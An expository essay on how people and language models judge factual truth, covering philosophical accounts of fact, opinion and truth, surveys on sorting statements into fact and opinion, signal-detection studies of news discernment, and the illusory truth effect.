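# Can language models tell what is a fact? Human and machine judgements of factual truth

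## What is a fact, and what does telling one involve?

A factual judgement is a decision about whether something is true, such as whether a medicine works, whether a minister has resigned or whether unemployment rose last month. People make these judgements all day, mostly without noticing, and now also ask language models to make them. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more. These models are now used in web search, teaching, scientific research and fact-checking, so Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Intuitive Theories of Truth* whether people and models evaluate truth in similar ways.

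To answer whether language models can tell what is a fact, we need some idea of what a judge of facts is supposed to get right. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "fact" itself.

### Facts, factual claims and opinions

In everyday English, "fact" can mean something that is so, a true statement, or a statement that somebody could check. The philosopher John Corvino (*The Philosophers' Magazine*, 2015) searched the web for the difference between facts and opinions. The first definition he found, on a site about critical thinking, mixed up three things that need separate names: events, statements about events, and the evidence for those statements.

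A *fact* is what makes a true factual claim true. If there is beer in the refrigerator, to use Corvino's example, the beer being there is a fact whether or not anyone has said or thought so. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a fact is. Among the views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) are that a fact is a true proposition and that it is a piece of the world, such as an object having a property. Finding out whether there is beer in the refrigerator doesn't require settling that dispute.

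A *factual claim* is a statement that evidence could in principle show to be true or false, so a false statement can still be a factual claim. When Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) asked Americans to sort news statements for *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, their question described the category "factual statement" as applying "whether you think it is accurate or not". Mettler and Mondak (2024) use "statement of fact" in the same way in *Fact-opinion differentiation*. Their definition includes "2 + 2 = 22", as well as a newspaper's report of 44% unemployment when the reporter has misread 4.4%.

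A *belief* is a state of mind in which somebody takes a claim to be true. Knowledge requires more. On the traditional analysis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Most epistemologists accept that nobody can know what is false. For example, spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose did not know it if the team came back and won. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as a confident hunch about a coin toss that turns out to be right. But a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true partly by luck. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, described people who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true, and they had some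 reason for it, but it seems wrong to say that they knew.

An *opinion* is a statement whose acceptance depends on the values or preferences of the person judging it. "Green is the most beautiful color" is one of Mettler and Mondak's examples. Ordinary usage is looser. Corvino observes that people also apply the word to "the earth was created by an omnipotent God" and to forecasts of election winners, although each would be true or false regardless of anyone's preferences. Calling something an opinion also doesn't show that it is arbitrary. Many philosophers hold that "genocide is wrong" is objectively true, and Corvino objects to the retort "that's just your opinion" because it ends an argument in which people could still have offered reasons.

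### Three questions about a statement

Oktar and colleagues divide the judging of truth into three questions: can a statement be true, is it true, and should one assert it as true? They use these questions to organise research on how people actually think, and do not assume that people work through them in order or are aware of doing so.

A statement is *truth-apt* if it can be true or false. Commands such as "Close the door" are not truth-apt, and nor are questions. In less clear cases, Oktar and colleagues report that research has focused on two considerations. The first is whether people regard the subject as objective. They may see little sense in a shared truth about food preferences, for example. The second is whether people think anyone could find out the answer. A claim about divinity may seem to them a poor candidate for truth because no observation would settle it. Oktar and colleagues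 add that there is no principled theory of these judgements yet. Not every truth-apt statement is a factual claim. If there are moral truths, then "genocide is wrong" is truth-apt, even though no measurement will establish it.

People decide what to assert partly for reasons unrelated to whether the statement is true. "Birds lay eggs" is untrue of many birds, but it teaches a listener something accurate. A guide may tell a tourist "these mushrooms kill" when they are only mildly poisonous, because the exaggeration keeps the tourist safe. An employee bound by a non-disclosure agreement keeps quiet about things she knows are true. An observer therefore cannot infer what a speaker believes from an assertion or a silence alone.

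People also mix these questions up. In an experiment that Oktar and colleagues describe, participants knew exactly how accurate a statement was, but still judged its truth in opposite ways depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive. One suggested explanation is that people did not want to endorse something designed to mislead, or to lend credibility to the person who said it. If so, their concerns about asserting the statement affected their judgement of whether it was true.

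### What truth is, and what a judge would check

Philosophers have several accounts of what it is for a statement to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) is the main source for what follows.

On the *correspondence* account, a statement is true if it matches the way the world is. "Ramey sings" is true because the world contains a man, Samuel Ramey, who has the property of singing. A judge who uses this account compares the statement with the world by looking, counting or measuring. Philosophers have found it hard to explain fully what the matching consists of.

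On the *coherence* account, a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, which requires more than that the beliefs don't contradict each other. To tell whether a statement is true, a judge compares it with everything else she accepts. But it is hard to see how truth could depend only on a system of beliefs unless the world itself somehow depends on minds.

*Pragmatists* connect truth with inquiry and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) shows that their accounts differ considerably. Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with what investigation would settle on if it went on indefinitely, William James with what proves dependable and useful to believe, and John Dewey with what has withstood testing. On these views, a judge acts on a statement, watches what happens and keeps testing it. Useful falsehoods and truths of no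 use to anybody are a problem for James's version.

*Deflationists* think all these accounts wrongly assume that truth has a nature that a theory could explain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism, 2021). They hold that to assert that "snow is white" is true is just to assert that snow is white, and that the word "true" is useful mainly for generalising, as in "everything she told you is true". On this view, a judge deciding whether "snow is white" is true only has to check whether snow is white.

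Pluralists such as Michael Lynch suggest that truth may consist in correspondence to reality for claims about material objects, and in something closer to warranted assertion for moral claims.

Followers of any of these accounts should check most everyday claims in much the same way, for example by looking up last month's unemployment rate in the official statistics. The accounts differ over claims that nobody can check. Suppose someone flips a coin and never looks at it. It may be true that the coin landed heads, though nobody can tell. Or consider the claim that there is uranium in a region of space too distant for anyone to inspect within the lifespan of the universe. A realist, who holds that the world is as it is independently of what anyone thinks, will say that this claim is true or false anyway. A verificationist, who holds that to be true is to be verifiable, has no reason to say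 that it is either.

Any study of error needs the realist's distinction between what truth is and how people find it out, because without it there is no clear way to describe a judge who did everything properly and was wrong. The distinction also lets someone think that truth consists in correspondence and still use coherence, the central idea of a rival account, as a test. They can treat a report as suspect if it clashes with everything else known about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* includes an argument against this combination from Brand Blanshard, who held in 1939 that a coherence theory of justification leads to a coherence theory of truth. His argument needs the premise that a fully justified belief must be true, and anyone who separates truth from evidence will reject it.

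### Four claims

The claim "Unemployment is 10.5%" can be true or false once someone has fixed the place, the date and the rule for counting a person as unemployed. Mettler and Mondak imagine one person making this claim about the current rate in the United States, and another pointing to the website of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that publishes the figure, which gives the rate as 3.7%. The claim is then false, and the speaker ought to withdraw it. The same words could be true of another country or year, so a careful speaker would state the country and date. If the first person instead answers, "We're each entitled to our own opinion," he makes a second mistake by treating the rate as a matter of opinion. Mettler and Mondak call this kind of mistake, about which matters are factual, "meta-level misinformation".

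**"Unemployment is too high"** is an opinion, because two economists can agree on the rate and still disagree about whether it is too high if one of them is more concerned about inflation. Whether the statement is truth-apt depends on whether value judgements can be true, but a person can leave that question open and still see that the published rate alone doesn't settle the matter. Evidence is still relevant, since someone who learns that the rate is 3.7% and not 10.5% may well stop thinking it too high. Mettler and Mondak worry that voters who mistake the slogan for a fact will see no need to look up the rate. A person can honestly assert the statement as their own view, or replace it with a related factual claim that can be checked, such as "unemployment is above its average for the past ten years".

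The claim "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" is factual, because evidence can settle it, and false, because the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Yet only about a quarter of the people in Mettler and Mondak's survey classed it as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others were thinking, roughly, that people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion. Under Corvino's proposal, those respondents would be right not to call it a statement of fact. He suggests reserving that term for claims that have objective content and good support from the available evidence, and counting everything else as opinion. This fits common usage better than the stricter definition does, but it counts a factual claim as opinion when it is badly supported, which is when a listener most needs to hear that it is false. A teacher should not assert the claim about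 the Earth's age, but can truthfully assert that some people believe it.

Mitchell and colleagues put the statement "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections" to their respondents and classed it as borderline. The word "undermined" has no agreed threshold. If it means that fraud changed the winner of a particular contest, the claim is factual, and investigators can compare the number of fraudulent votes with the winning margin. If it means that talk of fraud has lowered public confidence, the claim is also factual, but the evidence would come from opinion polls, and it could be true in a country with no fraud. If the speaker thinks that a single fraudulent vote taints a result, the claim rests mostly on a value judgement. Nobody can give a single verdict on the statement until someone chooses a reading, and if the speaker doesn't choose one, each listener may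 understand it differently.

Vague words do not always cause this much trouble. Another statement in the survey was that the armed group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017. Mettler and Mondak concede that "significant" is subjective and that the item is, strictly speaking, borderline. But ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year, which is significant by any reasonable threshold.

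### How developers make an assistant, and two senses of "grounded"

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a model that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. People then rate or compare answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score well. Often a second model (a *reward model*) is trained to imitate the ratings and supplies the scores. Many developers also connect the assistant to search tools, which add documents to the text the model works from. The first stage of training rewards matching what somebody wrote, and the second rewards answers that judges approved of. Neither is the same as rewarding truth,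 though in areas such as arithmetic and programming a machine can check some answers directly. Oktar and colleagues point out that a model trained in this way has no direct perceptual access to the world, so it cannot compare a statement with the world firsthand. Text alone might or might not make up for this lack of access.

A judgement is *grounded* if it depends on a working procedure that would tend to expose it if it were false. The person who says "3.7%" after consulting the Bureau's figure has made a grounded judgement, because they would have said something else had the figure been different, and the figure would probably have been different had unemployment been different. The person with a hunch about the coin may be right, but their judgement is ungrounded because nothing was in place to correct them if they were wrong. A grounded judgement can still be false, since surveys have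 sampling errors and agencies revise their numbers. The judge also doesn't need to be able to defend it, as long as the procedure works. In that respect, groundedness resembles what epistemologists call process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.

Engineers who build assistants use "grounded" in a narrower sense, calling an answer grounded if the documents supplied to the model support it. Suppose a search tool fetches the newspaper report with the misread figure, and the assistant answers that unemployment is 44%. That answer is grounded in the engineers' sense, but in the other sense it is grounded only if something, such as a second source or a routine check against the Bureau's release, would have been likely to catch the error.

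## Can people tell a factual claim from an opinion?

To check a claim, people must first recognize that evidence could settle it. Since 2018, researchers in the United States, Israel and Europe have surveyed people to find out how often they recognize this. The scores are low, but some of the mistakes may come from the researchers' categories rather than from the respondents.

### The American surveys

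Mitchell and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,035 American adults in early 2018. Respondents read twelve statements on news topics and called each one factual or opinion. The researchers had classed five as factual, five as opinion and two as borderline. All five factual statements were true, and about as many statements in the set suited the political right as the left.

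About a quarter of respondents (26%) classified all five factual statements correctly, and 28% got two or fewer right. They did a little better with the opinions, where 35% got all five right and 22% got two or fewer. Most people got at least three right in each set, which Mitchell and colleagues called only a little better than guessing. For the factual statements, 72% did so, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison is less fair to people with perfect scores, since only about 3% of random guessers would get all five right.

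Mettler and Mondak's *Fact-opinion differentiation* used the same ten factual and opinion statements and added two more. The polling company YouGov put all twelve to 2,500 Americans in March 2019. The mean score was 59.9%. On the ten shared statements it was 64.6%, compared with 69.3% in the Pew sample. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose the researchers' label for each statement (wording shortened).

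| Statement | Label | Mitchell and colleagues | Mettler and Mondak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world | factual | 76 | 78 |
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | factual | 77 | 70 |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | factual | 68 | 73 |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid take the largest share of the federal budget | factual | 57 | 51 |
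| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | factual | 54 | 54 |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | factual | not asked | 26 |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | opinion | 80 | 73 |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy | opinion | 73 | 69 |
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | opinion | 71 | 61 |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | opinion | 69 | 58 |
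| Immigrants in the US illegally are a very big problem | opinion | 68 | 59 |
| Diversity helps make America great | opinion | not asked | 48 |

With only two possible answers, a score of 59.9% includes a lot of luck. To correct for this, Mettler and Mondak subtracted each person's wrong answers from their right answers and divided by twelve. Suppose someone knows six answers and guesses the other six. She can expect to guess three correctly, giving her nine right answers and three wrong ones. Her corrected score is then (9 − 3) / 12, or 50%, the share she knew. The 45.7% of respondents with six or fewer right answers received a zero. The average corrected score was 26.9%.

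Mettler and Mondak then measured how far people had answered along party lines. They counted an answer as partisan if the respondent called a statement that suited their own party a fact, or one that suited the other party an opinion. Three factual statements and three opinions suited each party, so a person who answered purely by party would get exactly six right, scoring 0 for accuracy and 1 for partisan error. Partisan error averaged 28.5%. Neither measure accounts for the remaining 44.6%, and Mettler and Mondak think most of it is guesswork.

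These figures slightly overstate how well respondents did. Someone answering by coin toss earns credit for getting eight right but loses nothing for getting four right, so a group of people doing this would average about 11% on both accuracy and partisan error. Without the floor at zero, a mean score of 59.9% would give an accuracy of 19.8%. Mettler and Mondak acknowledge the inflation and point out that both averages are still more than double what chance would produce. But the gap between 26.9% and 28.5% is too small to be strong evidence that partisan error is more common than accuracy.

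People who knew more about politics did better in both surveys. In the Pew sample, 36% of those with high political awareness got all five factual statements right, compared with 17% of those with low awareness. Mettler and Mondak found that knowledge of civics and current events, cognitive ability and education were all associated with higher accuracy. People with these advantages mostly gave correct answers where others guessed, but they made about as many partisan errors.

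### "Factual" as a word for "true"

Mitchell and colleagues also asked people who had called a statement factual whether it was accurate, and people who had called it an opinion whether they agreed with it. Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues found in *Americans overwhelmingly see statements they think are factual as accurate* (2018) that most respondents linked "factual" closely with "accurate". Of those who wrongly classed "Democracy is the greatest form of government" as factual, 92% said it was accurate. Of those who wrongly classed the statement about the federal budget as an opinion, 82% disagreed with it. Many people therefore seem to have used "factual" for claims they accepted and "opinion" for claims they doubted, even though they were told to set accuracy aside. But 37% of those who correctly called the budget statement factual thought it was wrong.

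This habit would not have lowered a well-informed person's score on Pew's factual statements, because all five were true. The claim about the Earth's age is factual but false, and only 26% of Mettler and Mondak's respondents called it a statement of fact. Guessing would have produced 50%, so most people must have been following some other rule. If they were sorting by truth, knowing some geology led people to get the item wrong. I would not conclude much from one item, though, and its religious associations may have led some people to treat it as a matter of faith. Some of the 26% presumably chose "fact" because they believed the claim.

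Europeans showed a similar habit. In July 2019 the polling company Kantar asked 6,643 people in ten EU countries to classify three factual and three opinion statements about the European Union, using a question modelled on Pew's. On average they classified 3.39 of the six correctly, when guessing would give three. Only 42% recognised "Climate change is one of the biggest challenges for the EU today" as an opinion. All three factual statements were true, but among people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion, an average of only 25% agreed with it, compared with 54% of those who correctly identified an opinion.

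The European results also show why factual statements and opinions need separate scores. People who trusted the news media more did better on the factual statements and worse on the opinions. They were more inclined to say "factual" whatever the statement, a general leaning towards one answer known as *response bias*. In the Pew survey, by contrast, Americans with a lot of trust in national news organisations did better than distrustful ones on both kinds of statement.

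### Partisan answers

Democrats and Republicans in the Pew sample tended to call a statement factual when it suited their side. Among Democrats, 89% called the statement about Obama's birthplace factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. For the opinion about the minimum wage, the figures were 37% and 17%. Attributing statements to particular news outlets made little difference, except that Republicans classified factual statements attributed to Fox News somewhat more accurately than Democrats did. Mettler and Mondak found more partisan error among people who felt warmly towards their own party's politicians and coldly towards the other side's, and the pattern was stronger for Republicans.

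Partisans might sincerely see the statements differently, or they might be using the survey to show support for their side. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, tried to separate these possibilities in four experiments with 10,614 respondents, two in the United States and two in Israel. They compare the problem to rating a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. A diner asked only about the food may mark it down to complain about the service, but a diner asked about the service first can complain there and then rate the food on its merits.

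In the four experiments, a control group only classified statements as fact or opinion. Other respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate, and then classified it. The partisan gap was smaller for these respondents in all four, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive answers, given to send a partisan message, inflate the gap by about 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

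Graham and Yair had expected accuracy to rise as well, but it did not rise significantly, and in Israel it sometimes fell. Their explanation is that expressive answers conceal both knowledge and ignorance. A Republican may know that the statement about Obama's birthplace is factual but call it an opinion in protest, which they term *hidden knowledge*. A Democrat may correctly call it factual out of loyalty, without understanding the distinction, which they term *hidden ignorance*. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call the statement factual when they have no other way to express a view, and 85% and 65% do so after being asked whether it is accurate. The gap falls from 30 points to 20, but if the groups are the same size, the overall share who answer correctly stays at 75%.

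It is less certain that the original answers were insincere. The diner in the analogy may have misunderstood what the question was about, and asking about agreement first could clear that up without exposing any pretence. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) reviewed earlier research on insincere answers to political questions and concluded that the evidence for them is "limited and ambiguous". It added that partisans who drop a convenient claim in an experiment often have other claims that justify the same loyalty. Graham and Yair acknowledge that some studies have found no expressive responding at all, but their finding about accuracy doesn't depend on sincerity. People who had already said whether a statement was true were still no better at saying what kind of statement it was.

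### Is the distinction sound?

A respondent's score in these surveys is how often they agree with the researchers' labels, which several critics think are bad. Firey, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the Pew survey in Econlib's *Hopefully you can't separate facts from opinions…* (2018). He uses "fact" to mean an accurate statement and "opinion" to mean a statement that someone believes, so the same statement can be both. He quotes the philosopher Harlan Miller, who compared sorting statements into facts and opinions with sorting objects into green ones and plastic ones.

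Mettler and Mondak reply that Firey confuses facts with statements of fact. They are right on this point, because Pew asked about factual *statements* and told respondents that these could be inaccurate. Firey's preference for other definitions doesn't make Pew's incoherent.

Firey's objection to the individual statements is harder to answer. Economists and policy analysts use data on crime, wages and public budgets to study whether illegal immigration is a big problem. His colleagues at Cato conclude that it isn't, and he expects analysts at the Center for Immigration Studies to conclude that it is. He argues that this disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, just as a disagreement among physicists wouldn't. He makes the same argument about the minimum wage and government waste.

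Evidence bears on all of these statements, but more on some than on others. Two people could accept the same estimates of immigration's effects and still disagree about how bad those effects must be to count as "a very big problem". The minimum-wage statement looks more like a factual claim to me. If the economy did well for years without a $15 minimum, most people would say that the increase hadn't been essential. Pew's label for that statement is therefore open to dispute, and a respondent who called it factual may have understood the task.

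The labels are even less reliable in ordinary conversation. *Don't Be Unfair to News Viewers*, a post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, distinguishes "thin" claims, which only evaluate something, from "thick" ones, which also contain or presuppose a description. A doctor who says that your cancer is going to be a big problem is summarising facts, for example that the cancer has spread and probably won't respond to the usual treatments. Someone who hears "immigrants are a very big problem" may likewise take it as shorthand for factual claims, true or false, about crime and public spending.

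Corvino argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that people confuse the fact-opinion distinction with three others: between the world and beliefs about it, between objective and subjective matters, and between describing and evaluating. None of the three matches the way people sort statements. People call a forecast of an election winner an opinion, for example, even though it concerns an objective matter and involves no evaluation. Corvino would drop the fact-opinion distinction and ask what reasons people can give for their claims. *Facts vs. Opinions* (2022), a paper on teaching philosophy, also recommends dropping it, because students who regard moral claims as "just opinions" see no point in arguing about them.

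Firey has the same worry about moral claims. He complains that, on Pew's definitions, "Slavery should not be legal in most cases" is an opinion that cannot be true or false. But Mitchell and colleagues define an opinion as a statement that reflects the values and beliefs of its source and that objective evidence cannot definitively prove or disprove. This definition leaves open whether an opinion can be true, so a person can call the slavery statement an opinion and still believe that slavery is objectively wrong. The word "opinion" does suggest a mere personal preference, which is a good reason to avoid it in a classroom, but not to conclude that respondents who sorted the abortion statement as Pew did made a philosophical mistake.

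Mitchell and colleagues treated two vague or predictive statements as borderline and left them out of the scores. One was the claim about voter fraud, and the other was that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism. Nobody could definitively prove or disprove the second because the policy's results were not yet known, and 74% of respondents called it an opinion. But the scored statements still contained vague words, such as "significant" in the one about ISIS, which Firey picked out. Mettler and Mondak concede the point, but add that of the 129 respondents who got the other eleven items right, only seven called the ISIS statement an opinion. This shows that people who otherwise sort statements as the researchers do also agree with them about this one, but not that the researchers' way of sorting is correct.

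Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, accept much of this criticism but want to keep the distinction. American libel law depends on it, since only a false factual statement can be libellous, and journalism relies on it to separate news from comment. They compare "factual statement" and "opinion" to words such as "mud" and "weed", which people use competently without being able to define them. Typical factual statements have clear, decisive evidence and are widely agreed on. Opinions need longer arguments and more interpretation, and many statements fall in between. One of their students did badly on the Pew statements when she applied rules from elementary school, such as "any statement with a number is factual". She was mostly right on a new set when she gave her first reactions.

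Their account fits the way people talk. A patient who asks for a second opinion wants a true diagnosis, and if two doctors disagree, at least one is wrong. "Opinion" here means a factual claim that the evidence hasn't yet settled. The drawback is that a claim can change category as knowledge grows. Hutchins and Kelley accept that "the Earth revolves around the sun" was once an opinion. Under the definition Pew used, it was always a factual claim, and astronomers eventually found the evidence for it.

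This ordinary use of "opinion" may explain some of the low scores. The factual statement with the lowest score in the Pew survey was about the constitutional rights of immigrants, which 44% of respondents called an opinion. Some of them may have meant only that they weren't sure, or that lawyers argue about it. Their answer differs from the *reference label*, the answer that the researchers treat as correct, but they may still have understood that courts could settle the matter.

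Unclear categories can't explain all the errors. The statement about Obama's birthplace contains no vague word, prediction or value judgement, but 30% of Mettler and Mondak's respondents did not class it as a statement of fact. Vague wording alone also wouldn't make Democrats and Republicans err in opposite directions on the same statements. I think the surveys give good evidence that party loyalty affects how people sort statements, and reasonable evidence that many people use "factual" to mean "true".

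The average scores are much weaker evidence about a general skill, because they depend heavily on a small stock of political statements. Ten of Mettler and Mondak's twelve statements came from Pew, Graham and Yair reused some of them, and the European survey included one similar to the minimum-wage item. Hutchins and Kelley report that their students do better with less controversial topics, so people would probably score higher on a test with plainer examples. They might well score lower on a test with more false factual claims, like the one about the Earth's age. People who label statements to train a language model can face the same ambiguity if their instructions rely on the words "fact" and "opinion".

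## Can people tell true claims from false ones?

Many respondents in the fact-opinion surveys seem to have judged whether statements were true, though the researchers had asked whether each was a factual claim or an opinion. Other researchers ask about truth directly, usually by showing people a mixture of true and false news headlines and asking how accurate each one is.

The number of correct answers is a poor measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (2026) points out that two people can get the same score when one believes every claim and the other believes none.

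### Separating skill from leaning

*Signal detection theory* deals with this problem by counting two kinds of answer separately. A *hit* is a true headline that the judge calls true, and a *false alarm* is a false headline that she calls true. The table shows four imaginary judges, each of whom reads 100 true and 100 false headlines. The figures for the cautious and trusting judges come from an example in Pfänder and Altay (2025), *Spotting false news and doubting true news*.

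| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers out of 200 | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 20 | 130 | 30 |
| Trusting | 80 | 50 | 130 | 30 |
| Believes everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The cautious and trusting judges have equal *discernment*, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. They differ in response bias, because the cautious judge leans towards "false" and the trusting judge leans towards "true". The last two judges have no discernment, but each still gets half the answers right.

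The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a threshold and calls everything above it true. Discernment is the distance between the two groups, and response bias depends on where she puts the threshold. The standard measure of discernment is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

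where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the cautious judge, d′ is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84, and for the trusting judge it is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84.

Subtracting false alarms from hits, as in the last column, is simpler but less reliable. Suppose the cautious judge became stricter and accepted only two of the false headlines. If she could still tell the headlines apart equally well (the same d′), she would accept about eleven of the true ones, and the difference would fall from 30 to 9.

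Confusing discernment with response bias can make ineffective training look effective. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) describe a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of training that seemed to help people spot false news. The trained participants had become more willing to call any headline false, but their discernment had not improved. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people are worse at telling true from false when rushed, but no more inclined towards either answer.

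### How well people do

Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news in every country and in 298 of the 303 results. For some of the studies, Pfänder and Altay also had individual ratings, from 42,074 participants in total. About 80% of these participants rated the true items as more accurate on average, while 12% rated the false items as more accurate.

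On average, the mean ratings of true and false news were 1.12 standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.12). Pfänder and Altay call this difference large, but it is compatible with many wrong judgements of single items. If the ratings of true and false items followed normal curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. Under the same assumption, a judge who called each item true or false using the best possible threshold would be right about 71% of the time when half the items were true, compared with 50% for guessing.

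Sultan and colleagues' figures are close to this estimate. They pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments, and 67.87% were correct.

People have some idea of which of their judgements to trust. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (2026) found that participants judged headlines more accurately when they felt surer of their answers. But participants who were overconfident in general, as measured by an unrelated perceptual task, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

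The two meta-analyses disagree about response bias. Pfänder and Altay found that people were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (*d* = 0.32). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 for true items, which is 0.40 too low, and 0.36 for false items, which is 0.36 too high. Sultan and colleagues found no overall bias. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones, though some experiments showed a bias towards answering "true" and others towards answering "false".

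The choice of headlines may explain much of this. Most researchers take their false items from fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and their true items from mainstream news. Three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection instead gathered fresh headlines automatically, and had participants and fact-checkers (or the researchers themselves) rate them soon after publication. The participants, 10,170 Americans, showed less discernment than the overall average and leaned towards believing. It would be a mistake, then, to conclude from the average of 0.32 that people are naturally sceptical. The 1.12 may also be too high for news in general, because fact-checkers tend to pick out claims that already look doubtful. (Whether fact-checkers agree with one another is a separate problem.)

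### Education, analytical thinking and party

Sultan and colleagues found that people with more formal education were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, but were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*, a summary for the public, concludes that educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation as anyone else. This slightly overstates the result, because the estimated effect on discernment was small but positive, with an interval that only just reached zero. The estimate also came from a model that held analytical thinking constant, so it would leave out any improvement in judgement that comes from education making people think more analytically.

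Analytical thinking was strongly associated with discernment. The researchers measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems are designed to have a tempting wrong answer. High scorers were also more inclined to call headlines false. Nobody knows exactly why they are better at discernment. They may spend longer on each headline, resist a first impression or remember more useful information, but these experiments cannot separate those explanations.

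In both meta-analyses, people were about equally good at separating true news from false whether or not it suited their party, but they were more likely to disbelieve news that didn't. Pfänder and Altay found clear scepticism only towards this unwelcome news. Sultan and colleagues found that the partisan bias was stronger among people with high analytical scores, who may use their ability to find fault with news they dislike. The effect was small, though, and Sultan and colleagues advise caution about it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found no link between analytical reasoning and partisan bias.

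Democrats showed better discernment than Republicans in Sultan and colleagues' data. Such comparisons depend on the choice of headlines, because a test with more false stories that flatter one party will make that party's supporters look gullible. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* acknowledges this imbalance in its larger set of headlines, but reports similar results on a balanced set.

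### From the test to ordinary life

The experiments usually contain as many false headlines as true ones, but most of the news people see is true. If a reader with the average accuracy that Sultan and colleagues found saw 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false, she would believe about 16 of the false ones and reject about 299 of the true ones. Roughly nine in ten of the headlines she rejected would be true. These numbers are only an illustration, because a real reader would probably become more trusting if she knew that false headlines were rare. But they support Pfänder and Altay's argument that disbelieving true news may harm people's beliefs more than accepting false news.

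Participants also know they are being asked to judge accuracy. Someone scrolling through social media may not be thinking about accuracy and could do worse. But people outside the laboratory can avoid sources they distrust, ask a friend or read past the headline. They also form many of their beliefs from conversation, school and personal experience, which a test of headlines doesn't cover.

It is also unclear how much participants know about the events in the headlines. Pfänder and Altay report that false news tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true news, and readers may notice this. Some may also have already seen fact-checks of the claims. A reader who rejects a headline because it sounds sensational is often right, but her judgement is only weakly grounded, because she could not use this method to detect the same false claim written in sober language.

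### Repetition

Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, whether the headline was true or false. Only six of their studies measured familiarity, all by self-report, so believing a headline might also make people more likely to think they remember it.

Experiments on the *illusory truth effect* avoid this difficulty because the researchers control what people have seen. Participants read some statements and later rate the truth of both those and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, an average repeated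 statement would be rated above about 64% of new ones. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones, so repetition mainly makes people more likely to say "true", which helps falsehoods when people hear them most often.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found the effect each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* report that the effect also occurs on subjects people already have information or opinions about.

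The most common explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take this ease as a sign that it is true. Another is that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things the statement mentions, so the statement seems more coherent.

Both explanations allow that trusting repetition might be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that people become more accurate by giving repeated statements more credence, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. An experiment with 4,947 people tested this idea by varying how many of the statements were true. The effect of repetition was much smaller when most statements were false, and most participants in that condition did not show it. Ye and colleagues compared separate studies and found no sign that the proportion of true statements mattered.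 However, their estimate was imprecise and the studies differed in many other ways, so the experiment is the better test.

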